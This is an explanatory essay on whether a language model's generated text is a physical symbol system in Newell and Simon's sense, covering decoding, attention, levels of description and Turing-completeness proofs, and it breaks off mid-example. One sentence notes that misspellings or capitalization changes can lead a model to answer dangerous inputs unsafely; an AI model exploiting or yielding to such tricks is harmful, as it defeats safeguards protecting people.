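# Is a language model's generated text a symbol system running on a neural network?

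## Symbol systems, forward passes and the question of levels

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every item, usually a word or part of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly. During each run, the network multiplies and adds long lists of continuous values. After each run, the program picks a single discrete item and adds it to the end of the text, which becomes the input for the next run. Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. In a language agent, an ordinary program called the scaffold gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a repeated cycle of decision and action.

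This alternation between numbers and words bears on an old dispute in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. One tradition, dating from the 1950s, held that intelligence consists of building and transforming structures of symbols. A rival tradition built networks of simple units and held that thought is subsymbolic, meaning that it runs on numbers that individually stand for features finer than the concepts we would use to describe the task. A language model seems to fit both traditions, since it is a subsymbolic network that produces a string of words and then takes that string as input. Some researchers conclude that the text is a symbol system that runs on the network, roughly as a program runs on a chip. Others think the network does the computing and the text is only its output.

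### How a model generates text

A language model's basic unit is the token, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, but a 12-word German example in the book is split into 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token.

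Given the book's example text, "So long and thanks for", the network ends its forward pass with a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a simplified vocabulary of four tokens, the scores might be 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. No step so far is random, so the same tokens always lead to the same probabilities.

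Greedy decoding then takes the most probable token, so it picks "all" every time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this tends to produce generic and repetitive text, and most systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to its probability, so that "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally probable. The chosen token is added to the text. If it was "all", the next forward pass runs on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" then has a probability of 0.77.

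Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this process as a single rule. Let S(0) be the user's input, and let M stand for one forward pass together with the choice of a token. Then

S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k))

and the rule applies again and again until the answer is complete. Sampling looks like an exception, because the same input can then give different outputs. Levy and colleagues deal with it by counting the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its "random" draws, as part of the input. With the seed included, M is a pure function: it keeps no memory of its own, and everything one pass inherits from earlier passes comes to it in S(k), the token stream.

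Sampling adds information that the forward pass lacks. If the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, a random draw determines which comes next, and the token is the lasting record of that draw. If "all" is erased and the pass is run again with another seed, the text may continue with "the". Greedy decoding adds no such information, because the scores determine the token.

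In a forward pass, the network gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The vectors at each stage are called activations, or hidden states. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if the sentence ends in "too wide", "it" refers to the road. The network has to make the right connection to build a useful vector for the later words. At each layer, it derives three vectors for each position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Because each position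 draws only on itself and earlier positions, the vector for "it" can't reflect the ending of the sentence.

For the same reason, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. Software therefore saves time by storing them in a key-value cache, so that each new pass computes only the vectors for the newest token. The cache contains nothing that a fresh run over the same tokens would not reproduce, so it is not a second memory beside the text where the model could keep private notes. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on six models, which generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache under greedy decoding.

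A computer can recompute the vectors from the tokens and the network's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), but a reader may not be able to find the same information in the words. The vectors at an earlier position may hold the results of several steps of calculation that the text never mentions, and later positions can use those results through attention. Both sides of the dispute can accept the rule for S(k+1) and still disagree about how much of the calculation appears in the text.

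### What Newell and Simon meant by a symbol system

The computer scientist Allen Newell and the social scientist Herbert Simon worked together for two decades on programs that prove theorems and solve puzzles, and on models of how people do these things. They shared the Turing Award for 1975. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they set out to explain what a symbol is.

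Symbols, in their account, are physical patterns that can occur as parts of a larger structure, an expression. An expression consists of instances of symbols in some physical relation, for example one next to another. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions at any moment, and also processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. It is therefore a machine whose stock of expressions changes over time. (Newell and Simon's word for an instance of a symbol happens to be "token". The coincidence proves nothing, since whether a language model's tokens are symbols in this sense is the very thing in dispute.)

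Two further notions connect expressions to the rest of the world. An expression *designates* an object when having the expression enables the system to act on that object, or to behave differently depending on what the object is like. A system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Both definitions concern what the system can do, and neither requires that the expression resemble its object or that anyone understand it.

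Newell and Simon modeled designation on the memory address. In list processing, a programming technique from 1956, a list in the computer's memory can contain the address of another list. The address designates that other list because the machine can use it to fetch or change the list. Newell and Simon recalled colleagues who kept asking which list finally held the data, and who found it strange that there were only symbols that designated further symbol structures. A stored program is the natural example of interpretation. A pattern in memory stands for an operation, and the machine performs the operation when it reaches the pattern. The lecture also lists five further requirements, including ones on how long expressions last and how many the system can hold.

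Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized further to show general intelligence. Their standard for generality was human action, meaning behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

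They regarded this as an empirical claim that could be false, and they knew of no way to derive it by logic alone. They called it a law of qualitative structure and compared it with the cell doctrine in biology, plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease. Such laws are short and vague about detail, but they set the terms for the detailed work that follows. They can also survive exceptions. The germ theory was still a good guide to where to look for the causes of disease, even though many diseases do not come from germs.

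The hypothesis goes further than the familiar point that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that someone can specify. Newell and Simon held that a symbol system is an instance of a universal machine, but they were also making a claim about architecture, or how the parts of an intelligent machine are arranged. This distinction matters for language models because they all run on digital computers, and a digital computer running ordinary software is one of the clearest examples of a symbol system. Running on such a computer does not show that the model is symbolic too, just as simulating weather on the same hardware does not show that storms manipulate symbols.

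*Physical symbol systems* (Newell, 1980) defines "symbol" as part of its definition of a symbol system, so it is a further hypothesis that the term covers the symbols people use every day. The two senses are easy to confuse in generated text. Its English words are symbols to the person who reads them, but that does not establish what they are to the machine that produced them.

### The symbol level and the knowledge level

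*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) also explains what a "level" is. It describes a computer as a stack of levels that runs from electronic devices through circuits and logic to programs. Each level has a medium, components that process the medium, laws for assembling the components, and laws that determine how the assembled system behaves. The medium is bits at the logic level. At the program level, which Newell also called the symbol level, the medium is symbols and expressions, and the components are memories and operations. Each level must be definable both in its own terms, without reference to other levels, and by reduction to the level below, and the two definitions must agree. For example, a programmer can write a program without considering voltages, although each step of the program is also an event in the circuits.

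Not every system has a given level in this sense. One can describe any object by its mass and ignore its color, but not every electronic circuit has a logic-level description, because most ways of wiring parts together produce nothing that works as a bit. Similarly, some arrangements of registers and logic have no symbol level. A complete description of a neural network, including every weight, therefore does not guarantee that a symbol-level description exists, so someone has to find one and show that it works.

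Newell placed a knowledge level above the symbol level. At this level the system is an agent with goals, a body and a set of possible actions, and its medium is knowledge. The agent follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People predict each other's behavior this way all the time. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has said she will come, we expect her to turn up without needing a theory of how her brain stores the address.

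An engineer can point to the memory cells that hold a symbol structure, but knowledge in Newell's sense has no location. He defined it as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behavior follows by the principle of rationality. His example was a chess position. A good player could bring endless propositions to bear on it, such as propositions about whether the queen can take the pawn now or next move, and what happens if the bishop moves first. No finite list of sentences could therefore be the knowledge. At the symbol level, the knowledge corresponds to a data structure together with the processes that extract answers from it.

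Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete because in many situations it does not determine what the agent will do. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady or the Tiger?", in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other hides her rival, and must signal to her lover which to open. We could list everything she knows and wants and still be unable to predict which door she will indicate. To explain her choice, we would have to describe the symbol-level processes by which she made it.

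When someone says an AI agent "believes" a meeting is on Tuesday, they may be giving a knowledge-level description, meaning that the agent acts as a rational agent with that information would. Or they may be claiming that a particular structure in the system, such as a line in its notes or a pattern in its activations, makes it act that way. Statements about an agent's plans can also be read in these two ways. A person can be confident of the knowledge-level description without knowing where the structure is.

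### Exact and approximate implementation

What would it take for a network to implement a symbol system? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise answer. They describe both the computation and the system that runs it as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule that fixes the value of each variable, often from the values of others. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for instance by holding a variable at a chosen value. Then they look for a translation from the low-level model L to the high-level model H that satisfies

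τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

where "Run" gives the values that all the variables end up with, τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω finds the high-level counterpart of each low-level intervention. In words: interfere with the machinery and translate the outcome, or translate the interference and apply it to the computation, and the results agree. For the low-level system to count as an implementation, Geiger and colleagues also require that the translation regroup the low-level variables in an orderly way.

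Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a puzzle from animal psychology. An animal or a machine sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, both matching or both mismatched. One procedure is to check whether the first pair matches, check the second pair, and compare the two verdicts. Geiger and colleagues build a small neural network of thirteen numerical variables, none of which is a verdict on its own. But two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects of the first pair. Both units are zero exactly when the objects match, so together they correspond to the first verdict. If the network is given a mismatched first pair and both units are forced to zero, its output is what the procedure would give if someone had overwritten its first verdict with "same". Since the correspondence holds across all the interventions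 that the translation covers, the network implements the procedure.

The requirement about interventions matters because, without it, a mapping would only have to match the states a system actually passes through, and we could find such a mapping between almost any physical object and almost any program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pressed this objection against looser theories. How much freedom the mapping should have is still debated, and more freedom makes it easier to "find" a computation in a network.

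A program on a chip is the standard example of exact implementation. Unless the hardware fails, each instruction does what the manual specifies, and a programmer can predict every step without considering the chip's physics. Newell granted that even these levels are approximations, since a circuit error can produce behavior that makes no sense at the level of the program. But such errors are rare, and engineers treat them as faults to repair.

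The gas laws relate to molecules in a looser way. The ideal gas law connects pressure, volume and temperature, so a physicist can describe a gas without tracking its huge number of moving particles. It works very well for thin gases and less well as they get denser. The law summarizes what the molecules do within a certain range, so its failure outside that range doesn't mean that any molecule has malfunctioned. To explain the departure, a physicist has to go back to the molecules and the forces between them.

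In many cases it is hard to say which computation a system implements. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step procedure except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements a different computation that includes this exception. There may still be good reason to say it implements the simpler procedure, for instance if that procedure better predicts its behavior elsewhere, or if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. The odd answer is also a mistake only relative to the simpler procedure. The same problem arises when a language model works through a long division in writing and makes a mistake on one line. It may be running the division algorithm with a fault, or doing something else that usually looks like division.

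### The question and five answers to it

Given the seed, the rule S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)) determines each state of the token stream exactly from the one before. Every language model therefore has an exact description in terms of discrete tokens, even a model that produces gibberish, so such a description cannot be enough for a symbol level. M in this description is the whole network, and a level that needs the whole network to state its laws is not defined in its own terms. A symbol level would need expressions in the text that designate things, and processes on those expressions that can be described without referring to the weights. The question is whether the text a model generates, in a chain of thought or in an agent, meets that standard, with the network as its implementation. There are five main positions, some of which can be true together.

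- The text is the symbol system: its words are the expressions, and the network supplies the processes that read and extend them.
- The text approximates a symbol system: rules describe it about as well as the gas laws describe a gas, while the exact laws hold only of the network, a view that borrows from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.
- The text only stores results: the reasoning takes place in the hidden states, and the tokens carry its products from one forward pass to the next.
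- The symbols are inside the activations: the network has learned to form and manipulate structured representations of its own, whatever the text happens to contain.
- The symbols belong to the surrounding program: the scaffold, with its memories, tools and cycle of decisions, is the symbol system, and the model is one component of it.

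## The case that generated text is a physical symbol system

Newell died in 1992 and Simon in 2001, years before the first large language models, so asking whether generated text fits their 1976 definition means applying it to a case they never discussed. Suppose, for example, that a user says Anna has 17 coins and Ben has one fewer than three times as many, and asks how many Ben has. The model writes: "Let A be 17. To find B, multiply A by 3 and subtract 1. A times 3 is 51. 51 minus 1 is 50. So B is 50."

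Generated text easily matches the first parts of the definition. The symbols are tokens such as "A" and "17". "Let A be 17" is an expression because it consists of symbols physically related by their order in the computer's memory. The token stream is the collection of expressions the system holds at a given moment. Each forward pass, together with the choice of a token, is a process that extends the collection.

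Designation is harder to establish. For Newell and Simon, "A" designates the expression "17" if the model, given "A", can behave in ways that depend on "17". We could test this by changing the first line to "Let A be 19" and having the model continue from "A times 3 is". If it writes 57, its behavior depends on the number. But a forward pass takes the whole token stream as input, including the number, so the output might depend on the number without depending on "A".

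A better check adds a second line, "Let C be 40", and varies only the name. If the model continues "A times 3 is" with 51 and "C times 3 is" with 120, then the name determines which number it uses, and "A" works much like the memory addresses on which Newell and Simon modeled designation. Language models have a suitable mechanism for this in attention, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) likens to the memory addressing of symbolic computing, since information at one position in a sequence can direct attention to another.

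The token "17" also designates something outside the text, namely Anna's coins. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) quotes a 1980 passage in which Newell explained how an expression can do this. The system first creates the expression in a way that depends on the entity, and a process later takes the expression as input and behaves accordingly. If Anna had owned 19 coins, the user would have typed 19, and a model that calculates correctly would have answered 56 without needing any contact with the coins.

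The example also contains interpretation. "Multiply A by 3 and subtract 1" designates a process, which the model then carries out in two lines. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) relies on the same feature when it treats language models with extra training in following instructions as symbolic systems. Its symbols are whole natural-language instructions, which get their meaning from the model's internal representations. Newell and Simon would have called an instruction an expression, since it has parts that can recur elsewhere, but the idea is close to theirs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the text resembles symbolic reasoning, which is not enough to meet the definition of a symbol system. It describes the models as purely connectionist, meaning that they are entirely neural networks, and describes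 the text they write while solving school mathematics problems as "reminiscent of human multi-step symbolic reasoning".

### The five further requirements

Newell and Simon listed five more conditions for a system capable of designation and interpretation. They had space for only a sentence or two on each, so applying them takes some judgment.

A symbol must be free to designate any expression. The model could have written "Let A be the sentence above" or "Let A be the list of primes below 100", and it could have used "blick" instead of "A". Nothing in the network's design ties a name to one kind of expression. However, most words already have a meaning, which can make a new assignment harder to follow. A user can tell a model that "7" will now mean 4, but the training data contains countless uses of "7" in its usual sense. According to Griffiths and colleagues, the statistics of the training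 data can disrupt a model's systematic reasoning, and both people and models judge logical validity worse when their knowledge of the world interferes. The text still meets the requirement, because these errors affect how well the system uses an assignment, not which assignments it allows.

The next condition is much harder to judge. It requires that, for every process the machine can carry out, some expression designates that process. A conventional computer meets this condition because its makers give each instruction a code. Nobody has listed the expressions that designate a language model's processes. English has names for many things the model can do, such as multiplying and translating, but no sentence obviously names what its fourteenth layer does to a vector, or whatever enables it to end a line of verse well.

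Newell's account of levels helps explain why text need not name what a layer does. A computer's instruction codes do not name the switching of single transistors either, because that switching belongs to a lower level, and only processes at the symbol level need names. The line of verse is a stronger counterexample, since choosing words is what the system does at the level of text. A defender can point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. A user who shows the model three weak endings with their improved versions may evoke the right process without having a name for it.

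The strength of this reply depends on what it means for a text to designate a process. If each text designates whatever process it sets off, a model meets the requirement, because everything it does is a response to some text. But so does any program that takes input, which makes the requirement trivial. On a more demanding reading, a user or the model itself should be able to call up a process at will, in a new context and on new material. No one has shown that this is possible for everything a model can do, so the requirement remains unproven.

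Newell and Simon also required processes for creating any expression and for modifying any expression in arbitrary ways. The first requirement is easier for a language model to meet. A model will usually write a given sentence on request, and it constantly composes new ones. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early and small model by current standards, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. A model that samples from the full distribution could also produce any text that fits in its context, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. This is weaker support, since most texts would be extremely unlikely and luck is a poor process for creating them.

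The text doesn't meet the requirement for modification. Under the rule S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)), each step adds a token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If a later step shows that Anna actually has 19 coins, the model can't change the first line. It can write "Correction: A is 19" and continue from there, as a bookkeeper who writes in ink adds a correcting entry instead of erasing the old one.

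Being unable to alter earlier text is less of a handicap than it seems. Newell and Simon called the kinship between their symbol systems and the programming language Lisp "truly brotherly", and a Lisp programmer can build a new list instead of altering an old one without losing any computing power. But once a Lisp program has switched to the new list, the old one has no further effect, whereas the token "17" stays in the input of every later forward pass, and a later line may still use it. Writing a correction therefore amounts to modification only if the model consistently uses the latest version. If the requirement is taken literally, the text meets the part about creation but not the part about modification. The core definition also includes modification and destruction among a symbol system's processes, so the text falls short of that too. A program around the model can delete or rewrite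 text, but then the symbol system includes that program as well as the model and its chain of thought.

The same inability to edit makes the stability requirement easy to meet. Expressions must persist until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and "Let A be 17" will still be there, letter for letter, ten thousand tokens later. A model may fail to use an old line, but the line does not decay as human memories do.

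Finally, the number of expressions that the system can hold must be "essentially unbounded". A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, about a million in some current models. But every physical computer has a finite memory too, so "essentially" has to allow for some limit, and Newell and Simon were thinking of machines with far less memory than a modern phone. Adding memory to a computer usually doesn't affect how well its programs use the memory they already had. Longer sequences can be a problem for neural networks, however. Griffiths and colleagues note that many networks generalize poorly to sequences longer than those they were trained on, although newer ways of encoding a token's position help, and that people also lose track of sentences with many nested clauses. Generated text therefore meets the requirement as a computer does, but its capacity is harder to expand.

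Strictly speaking, then, a model alone with its text doesn't meet the full definition, because it can't modify an expression and nobody has shown that some expression designates each of its processes. But people would fail by that standard too. In excerpts Port collected for students in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell equates the hypothesis with the claim that humans are physical symbol systems. Yet people forget things without meaning to, and they can't name the process by which they recognize a face. A defender of the original theory could answer that human symbols lie deeper than conscious recall and speech, where the requirements may hold exactly. This is possible, but no one has found those symbols and checked. If we apply the definition loosely to people, it seems fair to apply it about as loosely to a chain of thought.

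### Is the definition too easy to meet?

Almost anything might count as a physical symbol system if the conditions are applied loosely enough, and designation on its own is a weak condition. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up and opens a switch that turns off the heating. Given the position of the strip, the thermostat behaves in ways that depend on the room's temperature, and it can also affect that temperature. Read literally, the 1976 definition of designation therefore implies that the position of the strip designates the temperature.

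This worry became a public dispute in 1993, when Alonso Vera and Simon classified ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle using camera images, as a physical symbol system. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, disagreed. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) complained that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis by forcing the network into it. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected to a different part of the theory, the idea that brain structures are similar in kind to the symbols people create. His objection has less force against generated text, because its tokens are ordinary written words.

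*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) loosens the definition further. It reduces a symbol to an atom, which is something that has no smaller atoms inside it and is distinct from other atoms. Composition, designation and interpretation become optional. A simple neural network then qualifies as a "hybrid" symbol system, in which nodes are symbols carrying numbers and links designate the process of multiplying by a weight. Rosenbloom intends this result, because he wants the success of neural networks to count in favor of a revised hypothesis. However, this definition is too broad to be useful for generated text. If the network is already a symbol system before it generates any text, the text needs no special explanation, and the definition no longer distinguishes computing in vectors from reasoning in sentences.

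Under Newell's slightly tighter later definition, which Augusto quotes from *Physical symbol systems*, X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behavior depends on Y when P takes X as input. Anyone who claims that a token designates something must then name the process that uses it. This requirement is useful, but it doesn't exclude the thermostat, whose switch can serve as P, or much in a language model. Every token in the stream shifts the probabilities of the next one at least slightly, so almost every token would designate almost every other relative to the forward pass.

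The generality that Newell had in mind does help. In the passage about creating an expression at one time and using it at another, he wrote of "any entity", whether in the machine's memory or in the outside world. The thermostat's strip follows the present temperature of one room, and nobody can reassign it to yesterday's temperature or to the price of heating oil. The "A" in the coin problem could have stood for anything, and it keeps its assignment while the model writes about other matters. Augusto also describes Newell's 1990 version, in which symbols are patterns that provide access to "distal structures", or structures located elsewhere.

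A cruder program might choose each word by looking up in a large table which words most often follow the previous two. It produces a stream of text, takes that text as input and follows the rule for S(k+1) just as a language model does. But when it reaches "A times 3 is", its next word depends only on "3 is", and would be the same whether the first line set A to 19 or to a million. "A" gives this program no access to the number, and an instruction only makes it produce the words that usually come next. So the definition of designation, though weak, does exclude some programs that write fluent-looking English, provided that we ask about particular symbols and what they are supposed to designate.

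The 1976 definition and the 1980 formula still count too much as designation. If changing 17 to 19 caused a model to write "fifty" where it had written "50", its behavior would depend on the number, and both would count that as designation. To rule this out, we have to require that the output change in the appropriate way, with 51 becoming 57, and that the same hold for other numbers and other names. This requirement is close to the condition about interventions in Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation. With it, the idea that generated text contains symbols becomes a substantive empirical claim, which researchers can test by altering tokens and observing what the model does next.

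### Rothschild's argument from performance

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues for a related conclusion without using Newell and Simon's requirements. His argument starts from what different kinds of AI system can and can't do. He thinks language models have vindicated neural networks as computing machinery and also demonstrated the importance of symbolic reasoning, with natural language as the symbolic system.

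The main premise is that only AI systems with extensive training on language are good at domain-general reasoning. A domain is a subject such as number, location, or the goals of other agents, and reasoning is domain-general if it can combine many of these in one inference. The standard is modest, as Rothschild's example shows. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others, and it answered that the roll would move toward the low side and might fall off, unless something stopped it. Rothschild contrasts this with programs that excel at a video game only after hundreds of hours of practice on it, while people learn a new game quickly. He also finds no system trained on video alone that continues a scene as sensibly as GPT-4 continues a text.

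Rothschild explains the difference by compression. Thirty seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. By his count, the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" needs roughly 192 bits, whereas a 15-second video of the theft needs about 12 million. The video contains much more information, such as the thief's appearance and the way the lock broke, but most of it is useless to someone who just wants to know whether they still have a bicycle. A sentence leaves out such detail and keeps what people care about. There are also far fewer possible next words than possible next frames, so a network can learn to predict the next word. Compactness alone isn't sufficient, since chess notation is also compact but can describe only chess, whereas language can express almost anything.

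This is an empirical claim. Rothschild writes that a video system with no language training would refute it if the system's continuations showed a good grasp of causes, agents and numbers. So would a program without such training that learned new games as fast as people do. In a May 2026 note, he writes that world models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, would deserve discussion if he were writing now, but would probably not change the basic argument. He adds that reasoning models, which are language models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 that generate a long chain of thought before they answer, support his conclusions.

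The best objection comes from Griffiths and colleagues, who write about the human mind. They point out that developers train neural networks on data generated by symbolic systems, including grammatical sentences and programs in formal languages. A network that learns to predict such data will behave in many ways as if it followed the rules. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, which is the problem a system solves, from the algorithmic level, which is the representations and processes it uses to solve it. Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level and the network's subsymbolic processing at the algorithmic level. If they are right, the success of language-trained systems may show only that a network can learn to solve the problem language presents, and it need not think in language to do so.

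Some of the evidence fits this view. Griffiths and colleagues mention that a change of capitalization or a misspelling can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous input, which is odd for a system that follows rules about what words mean. Rothschild concedes that language models receive the abstractions of language ready-made, whereas networks that process images have to develop some of theirs through training. The speakers who built those abstractions over many generations might then deserve much of the credit for a model's general reasoning.

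Still, the objection is stronger against what Rothschild says about training than against the case for generated text. Training data shape the network beforehand, but the "51" in the coin problem is an intermediate result that the model writes down and then takes as input. A description of the task at Marr's computational level relates 17 to 50 but doesn't specify how the system gets from one to the other. If the model needs the written 51 to reach 50, that symbol is part of the algorithm. Reasoning models therefore matter more to the argument than Rothschild's brief note suggests, but their success supports it only if later passes use what the tokens express. The tokens might instead help because each additional one gives the network another forward pass.

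## What the Turing-completeness results show

Newell and Simon called a symbol system an instance of a universal machine. A language model's text can therefore be a symbol system in their sense only if the model and its text together can carry out universal computation. The idea of a universal machine comes from Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described a simple device with a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step, a Turing machine reads the symbol in one cell, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a coded description of any other Turing machine and its input and produce the output that machine would produce. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can carry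 out every mechanical procedure.

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given as much time and memory as the task requires. This proviso allows for finite memory in the same way as Newell and Simon's requirement about the number of expressions. Several groups have proved, under different assumptions, that language models are Turing-complete when they generate text. Related theorems help settle whether generated tokens matter because of what they record or only because each one brings another forward pass.

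### What the network can compute with and without generated tokens

Almost all language models are transformers, networks built from attention layers like those described earlier. A longer input gives each layer more vectors to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before, stays fixed.

Theorists compare such a network to a circuit of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ). Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits may use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. According to earlier work summarized in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a single forward pass can solve only problems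 in TC⁰.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input is a long list of shuffles. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that finding the final order is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. A transformer that generates tokens can solve it easily by writing down the order after each shuffle, because each step then only has to apply one shuffle to the latest order.

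Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of generated text:

| Tokens generated for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L, the problems a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few pointers into the input |
| About n | All regular languages, the patterns a machine can check with a fixed number of states and no other memory, but nothing that requires more than about n cells of memory |
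| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The table reflects a more general result. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate the generation of those tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. Generated text therefore adds a great deal of computational power, but its length limits how much. The polynomial row overstates what is practical, since Merrill and Sabharwal expect that so many passes through a large model would usually take too much compute.

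*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for networks that round every number to a fixed count of digits, as real hardware does. One pass of such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without MAJORITY gates. If it generates T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, provided its vectors get slightly longer as inputs grow. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic examples of four tasks. Three of them seem to require many steps in sequence: composing permutations (the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit. Networks with a few layers could do these three when they generated intermediate tokens, but without those tokens networks needed many layers or failed altogether. The fourth task, addition with a fixed modulus, is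 in TC⁰, and one layer was enough to solve its simplest version without chain of thought.

Generating more text lets a transformer solve more problems, however long the text already is. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n, and that similar gaps exist at greater lengths. The usual way to prove such a result has one machine take the description of another as input and simulate it. Le and colleagues had to avoid this method because they found no clean way to define such a simulation for transformers, whose behavior depends on learned weights rather than a discrete table of transitions. This is slight evidence that a forward pass, by itself, has no ready-made symbol level.

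Extra passes alone don't explain the growth from TC⁰ to P, which requires tokens that depend on earlier results. If a model wrote a fixed row of dots instead of intermediate results, we would know the dots beforehand, so we could add them all to the input and run the network once. A polynomial number of dots would amount to one forward pass on a longer input, which is still within TC⁰, though the dots might help with problems inside that class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual proofs keep the simulated machine's state and tape in the generated tokens, and each further step of the machine starts from that record.

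The Turing-completeness results favor the view that the text is part of the computation. However, the theorems require only that tokens carry information forward. A model could do that in a code unrelated to the tokens' ordinary meanings, so the theorems don't show whether the token "51" stands for 51.

### How Gemini ran a universal machine

In the theorems so far, a mathematician chooses weights to show that suitable ones exist. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked instead whether a model already on the market could act as a universal machine. They used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 without changing its weights.

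The first problem was the context window, the limited number of tokens N that a model can take in at once. Ordinarily the window moves along with the newest token, and the model loses anything that drops out of it. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has at most V^N different full windows. If it chooses each token deterministically, it must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever, so it cannot perform universal computation.

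Schuurmans and colleagues therefore changed the window's position so that it starts at the beginning of a long string. Each output goes to the end of the string, and the window then moves forward by one symbol. The model cannot read an output at first, but the window reaches it later. They call this generalized autoregressive decoding. In *extended* autoregressive decoding, the model may also produce more than one symbol before the window moves.

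This procedure closely matches a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the only rule is to copy the first symbol, the string just rotates:

A B C D → B C D A → C D A B → D A B C → A B C D

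The string is thus a circular queue, in which whatever leaves at the front can come back at the end. To compute anything, the system has to change some symbols as they go past. In the following example, taken from the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, one symbol carries a mark, written as an asterisk, and each rule depends on the first two symbols:

- If neither has the mark, copy the first one to the end.
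- If only the second has the mark, copy the first one to the end and add a mark to it.
- If only the first has the mark, copy it to the end without the mark.

Starting with the mark on C, the system goes through these strings:

A B C\* D → B C\* D A → C\* D A B\* → D A B\* C → A B\* C D

After four steps, the letters are back in their original order and the mark has moved one place left, from C to B. If the mark represents the position of a Turing machine's head, the system has moved the head left without any device that tracks its position.

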